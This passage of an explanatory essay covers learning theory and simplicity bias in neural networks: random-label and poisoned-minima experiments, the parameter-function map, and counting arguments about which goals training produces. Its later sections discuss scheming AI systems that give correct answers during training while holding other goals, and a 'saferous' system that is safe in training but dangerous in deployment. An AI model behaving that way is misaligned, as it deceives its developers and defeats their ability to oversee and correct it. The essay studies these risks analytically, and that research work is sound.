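Another difference is that the bound counts inputs the learner has already seen. This matters very little here, because the 10,000 examples cover less than 1% of the inputs, and leaving them out would raise the limit only from 0.72% to 0.73%.

### New cases from the same distribution

The guarantee covers only new cases that come from the same distribution as the training examples. For example, a hypothesis might be right on every 20-bit input except the 64 that begin with fourteen 1s. If all inputs are equally likely, its error rate is 0.006%, and there is a 54% chance that 10,000 training examples include none of the 64. Someone who later uses it only on those 64 inputs will get a wrong answer every time.

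Sometimes the preference for simplicity causes the failure. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner whose inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings, where the correct label is the first bit. The learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0. Their labels are all 0, so the simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on every remaining string. If the training inputs are chosen by coin toss instead, the simplest fit is very likely to be the right function. They note that in such a small example, the result can also depend on the programming language. The CoinRun agent's training levels had a similar gap, since the coin was always at the right-hand end.

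### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The standard reply is that switching between two general-purpose languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, because an interpreter placed in front of a program written in one language lets it run in the other.

The constant matters little when there is plenty of data. A 100-bit interpreter adds 0.7 percentage points to the Occam bound for 10,000 examples, and 0.007 points for a million. With only three examples, the constant can determine the learner's prediction, because a difference of 100 bits changes prior weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, while the three pairs in the nineteen-number world narrowed the possible functions by a factor of only 6,859.

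Critics also object that any prior is a simplicity prior in some language, and Ebtekar and colleagues concede the point. For any prior, one can give each possibility a code whose length in bits is log₂(1/weight), rounded up, so that the most likely possibilities have the shortest descriptions. With a uniform prior, each of the 19¹⁹ functions in the nineteen-number world gets an 81-bit name, so they are all equally simple. One could also design a language with a one-symbol name for the awkward cubic, making it simpler than f(x) = x. The objection applies to Solomonoff's prior too. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter that, with a suitable choice of language, the prior's weight can be distributed in any way over strings of a given length.

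They adapt an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to AI safety. Let E be a condition that holds throughout an AI system's training and stops holding once people start using the system. Define "saferous" as "safe while E holds, and dangerous otherwise". Every safe response in training is then also saferous. "Safe" looks simpler, because the definition of "saferous" has to mention E. But in a language where "saferous" and its opposite are the basic words, the definition of "safe" has to mention E instead.

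### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to look for one assumption that could justify learning in general. Hume argued that all reasoning from experience assumes that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply that every such inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one.

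Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*. In the simplest case, the model is a set of hypotheses that the user chooses because they believe it contains a good one. We can only expect the algorithm to do about as well as possible with that model.

One common algorithm picks the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes in training. With N hypotheses and n independent examples, its expected error is within √(ln N / (2n)) of the error of the best hypothesis in the model. For 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 5.9 percentage points. The same bound limits the gap between the worst hypothesis and an algorithm that picks the hypothesis with the most training mistakes.

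They use the same reasoning to answer Wolpert's puzzle about cross-validation. Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 candidate methods on half of 10,000 examples and picks the one that does best on the other half. Its expected error will be within 2.6 percentage points of the best candidate's. Anti-cross-validation, which picks the one that does worst on the other half, will end up close to the worst candidate. Both results assume that the examples are independent and come from a fixed distribution, but they assume nothing about which targets are likely. The two procedures still tie when targets are uniformly random, because the best and worst candidates are then equally bad on unseen inputs.

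These guarantees don't determine which model to choose. They depend on how many hypotheses a model contains, so they are the same for the 361 straight lines as for the 361 cubics. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that defending a model leads back to earlier assumptions, and eventually to Hume's problem. They also note that the method is much harder to separate from the model in deep learning. Their account works best when a person can state and justify the model, which someone training a general-purpose neural network usually can't do.

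### Accessibility

Ebtekar and colleagues want a justification that covers general-purpose learners. Every such learner fails on some problems that another would solve, and Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows how common the failures are. He considers learners that predict an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time, and counts a learner as successful if it is always right from some point on. A sequence on which it succeeds consists of a finite opening followed by the learner's own predictions. There are only as many of these as there are whole numbers, whereas the set of all sequences is a larger infinity. Reversing every prediction also gives a rival that succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences. (Since Belot compares the sizes of infinite sets, his result doesn't give a probability of failure.)

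Ebtekar and colleagues respond by requiring a learner to keep up only with predictors that somebody could actually use. Building on work by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they favour programs that are *accessible*, which means they can be described briefly to someone who already has all the learner's information. For example, the shortest way to specify the text of *Hamlet* to someone with a computer but no internet connection may be a compressed copy. Someone with a connection needs only a one-line download command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title.

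Their guarantee starts from a fact about averages. Suppose a learner predicts using a weighted average of many predictors, one of which has weight w. The average gives the observed data at least w times the probability that this predictor gave them. If total loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability given to all the data, then the learner's loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, whatever the data are. For a program with a 100-bit description, the excess is at most 100 bits in total, or an average of 0.01 bits per prediction over 10,000 predictions.

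Ebtekar and colleagues refine this by counting only useful information. Up to a constant, a rival's advantage over their ideal learner is at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's program contains and the learner lacks. A program with next year's share prices written into it would win easily, but nobody can write that program today. They also prove that no short program can be expected to generate such information, even if it uses random numbers.

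This partly answers the objection about language. The learner can use any language it already has, with a few extra bits to specify which one. In the three-pairs example, they argue, it is easy to write a program that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only that 4 maps to 4. A program that chose the cubic that early would have to contain the equivalent of the other examples.

They are less satisfied with the evidence from compressible datasets and ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". That evidence is a track record, which can't justify a bias by itself.

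Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only comparative. The ideal learner may predict badly, but no accessible rival will do much better. If the world has no pattern that these learners can find, they will all fail. Nobody can compute the ideal learner, and the guarantee holds only for logarithmic loss. If we count right and wrong answers instead, there is a sequence on which the learner is wrong every time, even though one of the two constant guesses is right at least half the time on that sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, since no computer could construct it.

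Accessibility is thus a reason to prefer one prior over another, but it gives no reason to expect the world to fit that prior. Accessibility also depends on what the learner starts with. An untrained neural network starts with little more than its architecture, and whether that architecture favours short programs is a question for mathematics and experiment.

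## How neural network training departs from uniform sampling

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, and its parameters set how strongly those units are connected. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings match the training labels perfectly but produce different outputs for other inputs. If training picked uniformly at random from all the functions that fit those labels, the network's accuracy on new inputs would be no better than chance.

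### Fitting random labels

Neural networks can express functions that are not well-behaved, so a limit on what they can express does not explain their success. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten categories, then trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters, fit every random label. Its accuracy on the test photographs was 9.8%, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also fit the training set perfectly, but it got 86% of the test photographs right.

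The networks could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones.

Explicit regularisation (added measures that discourage overly complicated fits) doesn't explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues got the 86% without it. Adding two common forms, a penalty on large parameters and random cropping of the photographs, raised it to 89%.

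The results also make some standard guarantees useless. The earlier limit on excess error, √(ln N / (2n)) for N hypotheses and n examples, exceeds 1 if a network can produce any of the 10^50,000 possible labellings of the CIFAR-10 training set, so it rules nothing out. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is just over 100,000 parameters.

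SGD's bias toward simple functions must be a soft preference, like a simplicity prior, that still allows complicated functions when the data require them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also rules out the possibility that SGD can reach only a small class of simple functions, whatever the network could express in principle. No simple function fits random labels, so networks limited to simple functions would have made mistakes on the training data, but the networks made almost none.

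Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fit all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share that were random, reaching 90% when every label was random. So the networks learned whatever pattern remained while memorising the exceptions. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on randomly labelled photographs and then on new ones. The first round of training sometimes helped with the second, and sometimes hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

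### Poisoned minima

The random-label networks did badly on test data because their training data had nothing to teach. This leaves open whether a network with true labels could also have ended up with a terrible solution. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, went looking for such solutions. They trained networks to label the training examples correctly and, at the same time, to label a second "poison" set from the same source incorrectly. The quantity to minimise was

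(1 − β) × (loss on the training set) + β × (reversed loss on the poison set),

where the reversed loss is low when the labels are wrong, and β sets how much the poison counts.

They first used a toy problem with two classes of points in a spiral. Ordinary SGD fit the training points and got 98.5% of the test points right. Huang and colleagues then went back along the path SGD had taken and started poisoned training from points on it. Near each of these points, they found parameter settings with almost perfect training accuracy and test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. (Such settings are called *minima* because small changes to the parameters don't reduce the loss any further.)

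On photographs of house numbers, the poisoned network still fit all the training data, but its test accuracy was 28.2% instead of 97.1%. This is still well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. So there are solutions that fit the training data but generalize poorly, and ordinary training doesn't end up at them. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* relies on this experiment in its case against counting goals.

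Huang and colleagues think SGD misses the bad minima because they take up little space. Around each minimum is a basin, a region of parameter settings where the training loss stays low. A bad solution tends to have class boundaries that run very close to the training points, so a small change to the parameters mislabels some of them, which makes the basin narrow. In a space with many dimensions, small differences in width become huge differences in volume. For one of their networks, which had about 270,000 parameters, a basin that is 9% wider in every direction has over 10^10,000 times the volume. For the house-number photographs, they estimated that good basins had at least that many times the volume of bad ones.

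The estimate is rough because it measures each basin's width in only 3,000 random directions and raises those widths to such a high power that the few largest dominate the average. Rescaling a network's parameters can also change the apparent width without changing the function the network computes, and Huang and colleagues leave open how volume should be defined.

Later work has found the same general pattern. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) extended the experiment to CIFAR-10 and to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with training sets of 5,000 and 6,000 images. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the training set made the basins noticeably smaller. Solutions in narrow basins are hard to find but, as the title suggests, they can still do well on new data.

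### The parameter-function map

Some of the departure from uniform sampling over functions is present before training begins. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the *parameter-function map*, which relates each setting of a network's parameters to the function it computes. Many settings can give the same function, so drawing settings uniformly can make some functions much more likely than others. Similarly, when two dice are rolled, every ordered pair of faces is equally likely, but a total of 7 is six times as likely as a total of 12.

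The researchers chose a network small enough for the same function to turn up repeatedly. It had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes/no output, for a total of 2,001 parameters. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers set the parameters at random up to ten billion times, without training the network, and counted how often each function appeared.

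Some functions came up many times in the ten billion draws, whereas if all the functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The rth most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), which is 1.1% for the most common one. If this formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, and the most common functions, one in every 18 quintillion, account for half of the total probability. Most of that range is extrapolation, because a sample of ten billion is too small to measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

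The common functions were simple by several measures, including how much a compression algorithm could shorten the table of 128 outputs and the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. These measures weren't built from the network's own probabilities, which weakens the earlier objection that any prior is a simplicity prior in some language.

There is also a general reason why common functions should be simple. A code based on the network's own probabilities, like the one described earlier for any prior, would give a function that comes up once in a thousand draws a name of about ten bits. Its full description would then take those ten bits plus a description of the network, so if the network is easy to describe, the function can't be very complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues use an inequality of this kind,

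P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the complexity of function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The inequality doesn't show that any function is more common than the others. It says only that if some are, they must be simple, which is why they needed the experiment.

#### Weakening the bias

In this early work, nobody could change the simplicity bias by much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They kept the seven yes/no inputs but used a ten-layer network whose units apply an S-shaped function called tanh. Drawing such a network's random parameters from a wider distribution weakens the bias.

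The networks trained on the correct answers for 64 of the 128 inputs until they fit all 64, and were then tested on the rest. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data. A comparison learner that picked uniformly at random among these functions did no better than chance. The network with the standard bias did well when the target was simple, and the network with the weaker bias did significantly worse.

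Even with the weaker bias, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough to favor simple functions as a group, because the number of functions grows with complexity, to roughly 2ᴷ at complexity K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. The standard network came close to this. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the total at each level grows as 2^(0.1K), so functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

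Widening the distribution of random parameters also changes where SGD starts, so comparing the two networks doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prior. Mingard and colleagues provide a second check that doesn't depend on this comparison. If training amounts to drawing functions from the prior and keeping only those that fit the training data, each fitting function should turn up in proportion to its prior probability. They used this to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be, and the predictions captured the main trends across different targets and amounts of training data. They also cite a 2021 study by Mingard and other co-authors, which found that SGD and random sampling give functions roughly the same probabilities for many datasets and architectures.

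They couldn't do the full calculation for images. But when they trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, wider distributions and more layers again worsened performance, as one would expect if these changes weaken the simplicity bias.

### Architecture

A network's design determines its parameter-function map, so different designs can generalise differently even if they all fit the training data. Zhang and colleagues found large differences of this kind on CIFAR-10. All four networks below fit the true training labels perfectly, without explicit regularisation.

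| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 50.5% |

The networks are similar in size and almost equally good at memorising. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters all over the image. If such a network learns to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect that edge anywhere. A fully connected network has separate parameters for every pixel and must learn about each position separately. The convolutional design suits photographs because objects can appear anywhere in them.

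Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a linear model, which adds up weighted features of the image. They gave it the brightness of each pixel and the products of pairs of pixels, for about 298,000 parameters in total. The linear model and a convolutional network with 270,000 parameters both fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, but the network got 92% of the test photographs right, compared with 49% for the linear model.

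This kind of built-in structure seems to matter less than it used to. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that designs with even less of it have largely replaced convolutional networks.

### Whether the optimiser matters

Huang and colleagues trained both of those models with SGD, so SGD alone doesn't guarantee good generalisation. But many researchers believe that gradient-based training itself favours solutions that generalise well, according to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022).

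A model with two parameters shows how training can depart from uniform sampling. Suppose it predicts a × (first input) + b × (second input), and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and the answer 2. Any a and b that add up to 2 will fit, including a = 100 and b = −98. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 always changes the two parameters by equal amounts, so it ends at a = b = 1, the fitting solution with the smallest parameters. Zhang and colleagues point out that SGD tends towards small parameters in linear models generally. Deep networks are much harder to analyse.

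Researchers can test whether the preference matters by replacing SGD. Huang and colleagues trained the same network with eleven gradient-based methods and two others, and it did far better than the linear model each time. They concluded that the shape of the loss function matters more than the choice of optimiser.

#### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, removed the optimiser altogether. Their "guess-and-check" method sets all the parameters at random, tests whether the network fits the training data, and starts again if it doesn't. They report that its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. This supports what they call the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise because good solutions take up more of parameter space than bad ones.

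Guess-and-check is feasible only with tiny training sets. If each guess had an even chance of getting each label right, fitting 32 examples from two classes would take about four billion tries on average. Chiang and colleagues used it to fit between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 with a network of just over 10,000 parameters. For larger training sets, they used methods that search step by step without gradients. The resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but they acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis.

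The comparison also depends on matching the networks' losses. Two networks can both label every training example correctly, but the one that does so by a larger margin has a lower loss. Chiang and colleagues rescaled the parameters so that they could compare random and SGD-trained networks with similar losses. Without this adjustment, SGD did much better, because most of the random solutions had high losses. This seems like a substantial concession, because SGD's tendency to reach low losses is itself a helpful bias. Low-loss solutions generalise better, and SGD finds them routinely while random guessing seldom does.

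#### Proofs about random solutions

Theorists have also studied random sampling mathematically, which avoids the difficulty of running it. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a rule that chooses uniformly at random among all the parameter settings that fit the data. It builds on a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and co-authors for networks whose weights can take only q different values.

A large network can imitate a small one in many ways. Suppose the large network has D layers of W units, and a small network with w units per layer can explain the data. The large network computes the same function if it contains a copy of the small network's weights and the connections through which its other units could interfere are set to zero. This fixes about wWD of the W²D weights and leaves the rest free. With W = 1,000, w = 10 and D = 10, it fixes 100,000 weights out of 10 million. If each weight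 can take q values, at least about one in every q^(wWD) settings computes the small network's function. As in the proof of the Occam bound, a function with an error rate above ε fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Once n is well above wWD ln q / ε, the settings that compute the small network's function therefore greatly outnumber those that fit the examples but have an error rate above ε.

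Madhow and Wang extend this to continuous weights. An exact copy then has zero volume, so the proof has to show that small changes to the weights have little effect. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their error bound is wdWD/n, where d is the small network's depth. The bound does not include a term for the full network's capacity to memorise.

The bound still allows random sampling to do badly in realistic cases. It assumes that a small network can fit the data, which is false for nearly all functions under a uniform prior. Wrong labels also weaken the bound. If a fraction ε of the training labels are corrupted, the bound is roughly Wε, where W is the layer width, so for layers of 1,000 units it gives no guarantee unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

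The proof is consistent with the chance-level result for the unbiased learner because that learner samples uniformly from functions, while this rule samples uniformly from parameter settings.

Other work gives SGD a larger role. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) analyses matrix factorisation, a model made by multiplying matrices, which theorists often use as a simpler stand-in for neural networks. It proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper, but in experiments by Chiang and colleagues, wider networks did better. The two studies use different models, so both findings could be right, but the volume hypothesis can't hold equally well for every architecture.

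Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better. The parameter-function map seems to explain much of why they generalise at all, at least for small networks. When the aim is to improve generalisation, even a few percentage points from a better optimiser can matter a great deal. Mingard and colleagues expect SGD to contribute more by learning useful features of the data.

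### Complex targets

The bias towards simple functions helps only when the target is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network's error rose with the target's complexity, and that the network generalised poorly on random functions. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the strongly biased network's advantage over the less biased one shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that, averaged over all targets, both networks would perform exactly as well as an unbiased learner.

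"Simple" for a network may also differ from what a person would call simple. Huang and colleagues trained networks to separate red and blue points arranged in rings. When the gap between the innermost red and blue rings was wide, the networks found a circular boundary. When the gap was narrow, they found irregular boundaries that picked out the red points and kept well away from the more numerous blue ones, even though a circle would still have worked. A circle would have run so close to the points that small changes to the network's parameters would have mislabelled some of them, so circular solutions occupied little of the volume of parameter space.

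### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a superficial feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. If every cow in a set of training photographs is standing on grass, a network could learn to detect grass instead of cows. It will do equally well on test photographs from the same source, and the mistake will appear only when someone shows it a cow in a different setting, such as on a beach.

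*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a solution's simplicity can be a warning sign. Object recognition took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a very simple solution to it probably relies on a shortcut. The paper proposes using a small network, which can learn only simple solutions, to detect whether a dataset contains a shortcut.

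The experiments on poisoned minima don't address this problem. Huang and colleagues judged solutions by test data from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works perfectly on that data counts as a good solution. If the shortcut is also simpler than the intended rule, the parameter-function map will probably favour it. The CoinRun agent's tendency to move right is a similar failure, although experiments on image labels can't show how often such failures will happen with goals.

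Volume might favour other unwanted solutions too. Image-recognition networks make mistakes when someone alters a picture in ways people barely notice, and Chiang and colleagues ask whether volume could be the cause. In one example, a class boundary had more than 10,000 times the volume of an alternative. They suggest networks may be fragile because of their architecture.

### Large language models

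Most of this evidence comes from small networks that fit their training labels perfectly. A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, which no model can do perfectly because the same opening can continue in many ways. So the question of which function training finds among those that fit every example doesn't apply to language models in exactly the same way.

A 2022 study by Bhattamishra and co-authors, cited by Mingard and colleagues, reports a simplicity bias in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that frontier AI systems roughly approximate an ideal learner that favours short programs, but they describe the evidence as preliminary. Mingard and colleagues are more cautious about extending their own explanation, because they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases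 that the optimiser introduces on top of an untrained network's simplicity bias.

Random guessing has also been applied to language models in a limited form. *Iterative RandOpt* describes a method that takes a model after its main training and makes many copies, adding random noise to the parameters of each. It keeps the copies that do best on a task, combines their answers by majority vote, trains a single model to reproduce the combined answers, and repeats the process. Using OLMo-3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, its developers report 92.9% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They say the method beat two standard reinforcement learning methods and an evolutionary one with the same amount of computing.

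The result suggests that parameter settings that do well on the task are fairly common near the trained model. But the search started from parameters that gradient descent had already adjusted on a vast amount of text, so the result doesn't show that random guessing could replace that earlier training. For a language model's later training, the relevant prior is over the functions near its current parameters, and this prior depends on both the model's architecture and the text it has already learned from.

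## Carrying the theorem over from functions to goals

The no-free-lunch theorem is about labels, and so is most of the evidence on how neural networks generalize despite it. Applying the theorem to goals requires a counterpart for each of its terms. Shah and colleagues supplied two of them by treating situations as inputs and actions as outputs. A *policy*, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, then takes the place of a function. The unseen inputs become the situations that arise during *deployment*, the period when people use the system.

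| Predicting labels | Acting in the world |
|---|---|
| Input | Situation |
| Label | Action |
| Target function | Policy the developers intend |
| Learner's guess at the function | Policy the trained system follows |
| Training data | Training situations and the actions that earn reward there |
| Unseen input | Situation that first comes up in deployment |
| Off-training-set error | Share of those situations in which the system does something unintended |

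The training data are the weakest match. In the prediction problem, the training labels come from the target function itself, but rewards come from whatever the developers could measure. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training reinforces, describes a coding system that earns reward for passing tests. If some of the tests are wrong, a system that only wants correct code will score lower than one that wants to pass the tests. The intended policy then doesn't fit the training data perfectly, so a count of perfect fits would leave it out. It might still survive training, which seldom eliminates every policy that falls slightly short. The example below assumes that the rewards are right.

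### Ten levels and two actions

Imagine a simplified CoinRun with ten levels. At the end of each level the agent turns left or right, and the developers want it to turn towards the coin. Two actions in each of ten levels give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies.

Training covers seven of the levels, all with the coin on the right. Each of these levels halves the number of policies that earn full reward, leaving eight, one for each combination of turns in the other three levels. The coin is on the left in those three, so only one of the eight policies does what the developers want in all the levels. "Always turn right" gets all three unseen levels wrong.

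The counting argument would be that seven of the eight policies are unintended, so training will produce an unintended one with probability 7/8. With twenty unseen levels instead of three, the chance of getting the intended policy would fall below one in a million. But however many unseen levels there were, a randomly chosen policy would still turn the right way in half of them on average. So a system can do what people want quite often even if the chance of getting exactly the intended policy is tiny.

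### Two averages

That 50% can come from two different calculations.

Suppose we know that the agent always turns right but not where the coins are in the unseen levels. If all eight arrangements of coins are equally likely, the agent will turn toward the coin half the time on average, as would an agent with any other policy. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over targets while holding the learner constant.

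Now suppose we know that the coins are on the left, but not which policy training will produce. If all eight policies are equally likely, the agent again has a one-half chance of turning toward the coin in any unseen level, because four of the policies turn left there and four turn right. The counting argument relies on this average over policies, with the target held fixed.

Ebtekar and colleagues present both versions for functions. They add that a learner could instead pick an arbitrary hypothesis that fits, which might do better or worse than a random one.

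Both averages follow from Wolpert's formula, which multiplies the learner's probability for each outcome by the world's and adds up the results. In an unseen level, the world's probabilities are 1 for left and 0 for right. If the learner's are one half each, the sum is 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½. The sum is still ½ if the world's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, or any other pair. Accuracy falls to chance if either the learner's probabilities or the world's are uniform.

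The two averages therefore need different answers. If someone argues that learning is hopeless because all targets are equally likely, a good reply is that real problems have structure. That reply doesn't work against the argument that training picks evenly among the policies that fit, because a learner that did this would do no better than chance even in a perfectly orderly world. A reply to that argument would need evidence about what training picks, such as the experiments on the parameter-function map.

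The averages agree only because every mistake in the example counts equally. Suppose some levels have a pit on the side away from the coin, so that an agent loses 10 points for wrongly turning right and 1 point for wrongly turning left. If the coin is equally likely to be on either side, an agent that always turns right loses 5 points per level on average, and one that always turns left loses 0.5. If instead the policies are equally likely, the average loss is 5 points when the coin is on the left and 0.5 when it is on the right. The average over targets now depends on the learner, and the average over policies depends on the target. Some mistakes by AI systems matter far more than others, so an accuracy of 50% would be a poor guide to the expected harm.

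Some people claim that AI will almost certainly be fatal because most possible minds have goals hostile to human life. Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI*, much as Häggström did against Dembski, that the possibilities have structure and nobody is drawing from them at random.

The structure Gyges has in mind is mostly in the training process. People produced nearly all the training data, and developers build new systems by modifying old ones. Such facts are relevant to the learner's side of the formula, and they show that a uniform draw from all possible minds is a very poor model of AI development. They don't establish that training favours the intended goal over a close proxy, and Gyges accepts that careless development could still end in disaster.

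A large count can support a claim about what is possible. Gyges quotes a 2008 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the claim "some mind has this property" has an astronomical number of chances to be true. In the ten-level world, listing the eight policies proves that full reward doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, but it doesn't show how often training will go wrong.

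### Weighting by description length

Suppose training favours policies with short descriptions, and each extra bit halves a policy's probability. "Turn towards the coin" takes 5 bits to describe, while the other seven policies take 12 bits each because they need exceptions such as "but turn right in level 9".

The intended policy then has 2⁷ = 128 times the weight of each of the other seven. Its probability is 128/(128 + 7), or about 95%, compared with 12.5% under uniform counting. The agent's expected accuracy in the unseen levels rises from 50% to 97%.

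But "always turn right" doesn't sound like a 12-bit policy. If it takes 4 bits, it has twice the weight of the intended policy, and the probabilities become:

- "always turn right": 256/390, or about 66%
- "turn towards the coin": 128/390, or about 33%
- the other six policies together: 6/390, or about 1.5%.

The expected accuracy in the unseen levels is now 34%, which is worse than under uniform counting, although the chance of getting exactly the intended policy is higher because nearly all the odd policies have dropped out. So a learner can be far from uniform without favouring the intended goal. The result here depends on a small difference in length between two short descriptions. If "always turn right" took 6 bits instead of 4, the odds would be about two to one in favour of the intended policy.

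More varied training can fix this problem. Adding one of the unseen levels to training, with its coin on the left, rules out "always turn right" and three other policies, which raises the intended policy's probability to 128/131, or about 98%. Similarly, in the real CoinRun, randomising the coin's position in only a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix the agent's behaviour, according to a commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Astronomically many strange policies would also have fit the extra episodes, so this result wasn't guaranteed. The commenter suggests that training didn't produce the strange policies because they were more complicated.

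The same commenter doubts that counting possibilities supports any conclusion once they have different weights. Most lottery tickets lose, so your ticket will probably lose, but this inference is valid only because every ticket has the same chance. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet you can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

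Another commenter replied that you can still count if you multiply the number of possibilities by their probability. That seems right, so the number can matter a great deal. With ten unseen levels, 1,023 unintended policies would fit the training data. If each took 12 bits to describe, they would together have 89% of the probability, even though the intended policy takes only 5 bits. If each took 20 bits, they would together have 3%. You therefore need the weights as well as the count to tell whether an unintended policy is more likely than the intended one.

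### Many goals, one policy

So far the example has counted policies, but different goals can produce the same policy. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the shiniest object will turn the same way in all ten levels if the coin is always the shiniest object.

Belrose and Pope discuss a version of this argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where nearly every small black dot in the air is a fly, a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as a frog that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he is mistaken to suppose that the frog has a precise inner goal at all. In their view, talk about goals is a way of summarising behaviour, and evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

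Counting goals can give very different results from counting policies. Suppose fifty goals lead to the intended policy and one goal leads to each of the other seven policies. A uniform choice among the 57 goals would produce the intended policy 88% of the time. If fifty goals led to "always turn right" instead, and only one led to the intended policy, the intended policy's share would be under 2%. Similarly, counting parameter settings can give very different results from counting functions, because the parameter-function map assigns more settings to some functions than to others.

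The philosopher Michael Huemer offers one way to choose between the two counts. He says that if one variable explains another, the principle of indifference should apply only to the one that explains the other. Suppose an AI system had a separate "goal slot", whose contents could change while the rest of the system went on pursuing whatever was in the slot. Its goal would explain its behaviour, so under Huemer's rule we would count goals, and the parallel with functions would no longer hold. Belrose and Pope reject both the rule and the goal-slot picture. They argue that such a design would be wasteful, because the system would have to keep information useful only for goals it doesn't have.

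Belrose and Pope may be right about goal slots, but treating goals as summaries of behaviour doesn't remove the original difficulty. They accept that two systems with different goals must behave differently in some possible scenario, and for a schemer that scenario may come only after training. The ten-level world still contains eight policies that fit the training data, however we describe the goals behind them. Belrose and Pope also list as an open question which patterns in a system's training data will have more influence in unfamiliar situations.

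### Goals that training does not narrow down

Each training level halves the number of policies that fit. It may do nothing to narrow down a schemer's final goal.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in a comment on the essay by Belrose and Pope. Another commenter had suggested that training should favour the simplest goal compatible with the problems the system solved in training. Byrnes replied that *every* goal is compatible with them, because a system that understands its situation can best serve any goal by giving the right answers for now. Carlsmith's version of the argument explicitly limits this to goals the system can still pursue after training. A level with the coin on the left rules out "always turn right", but not a schemer that wants paperclips. If a thousand such goals are possible before training, a thousand are still possible after any number of levels.

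He also argues that a simplicity prior doesn't remove the count. A system's description can be thought of as a line of code that ends with "the goal is", followed by a space for the goal. The intended system needs something specific in that space, such as "helpfulness". A schemer will do well whatever the space contains, so its description can stop at "the goal is" and let random bits fill the rest.

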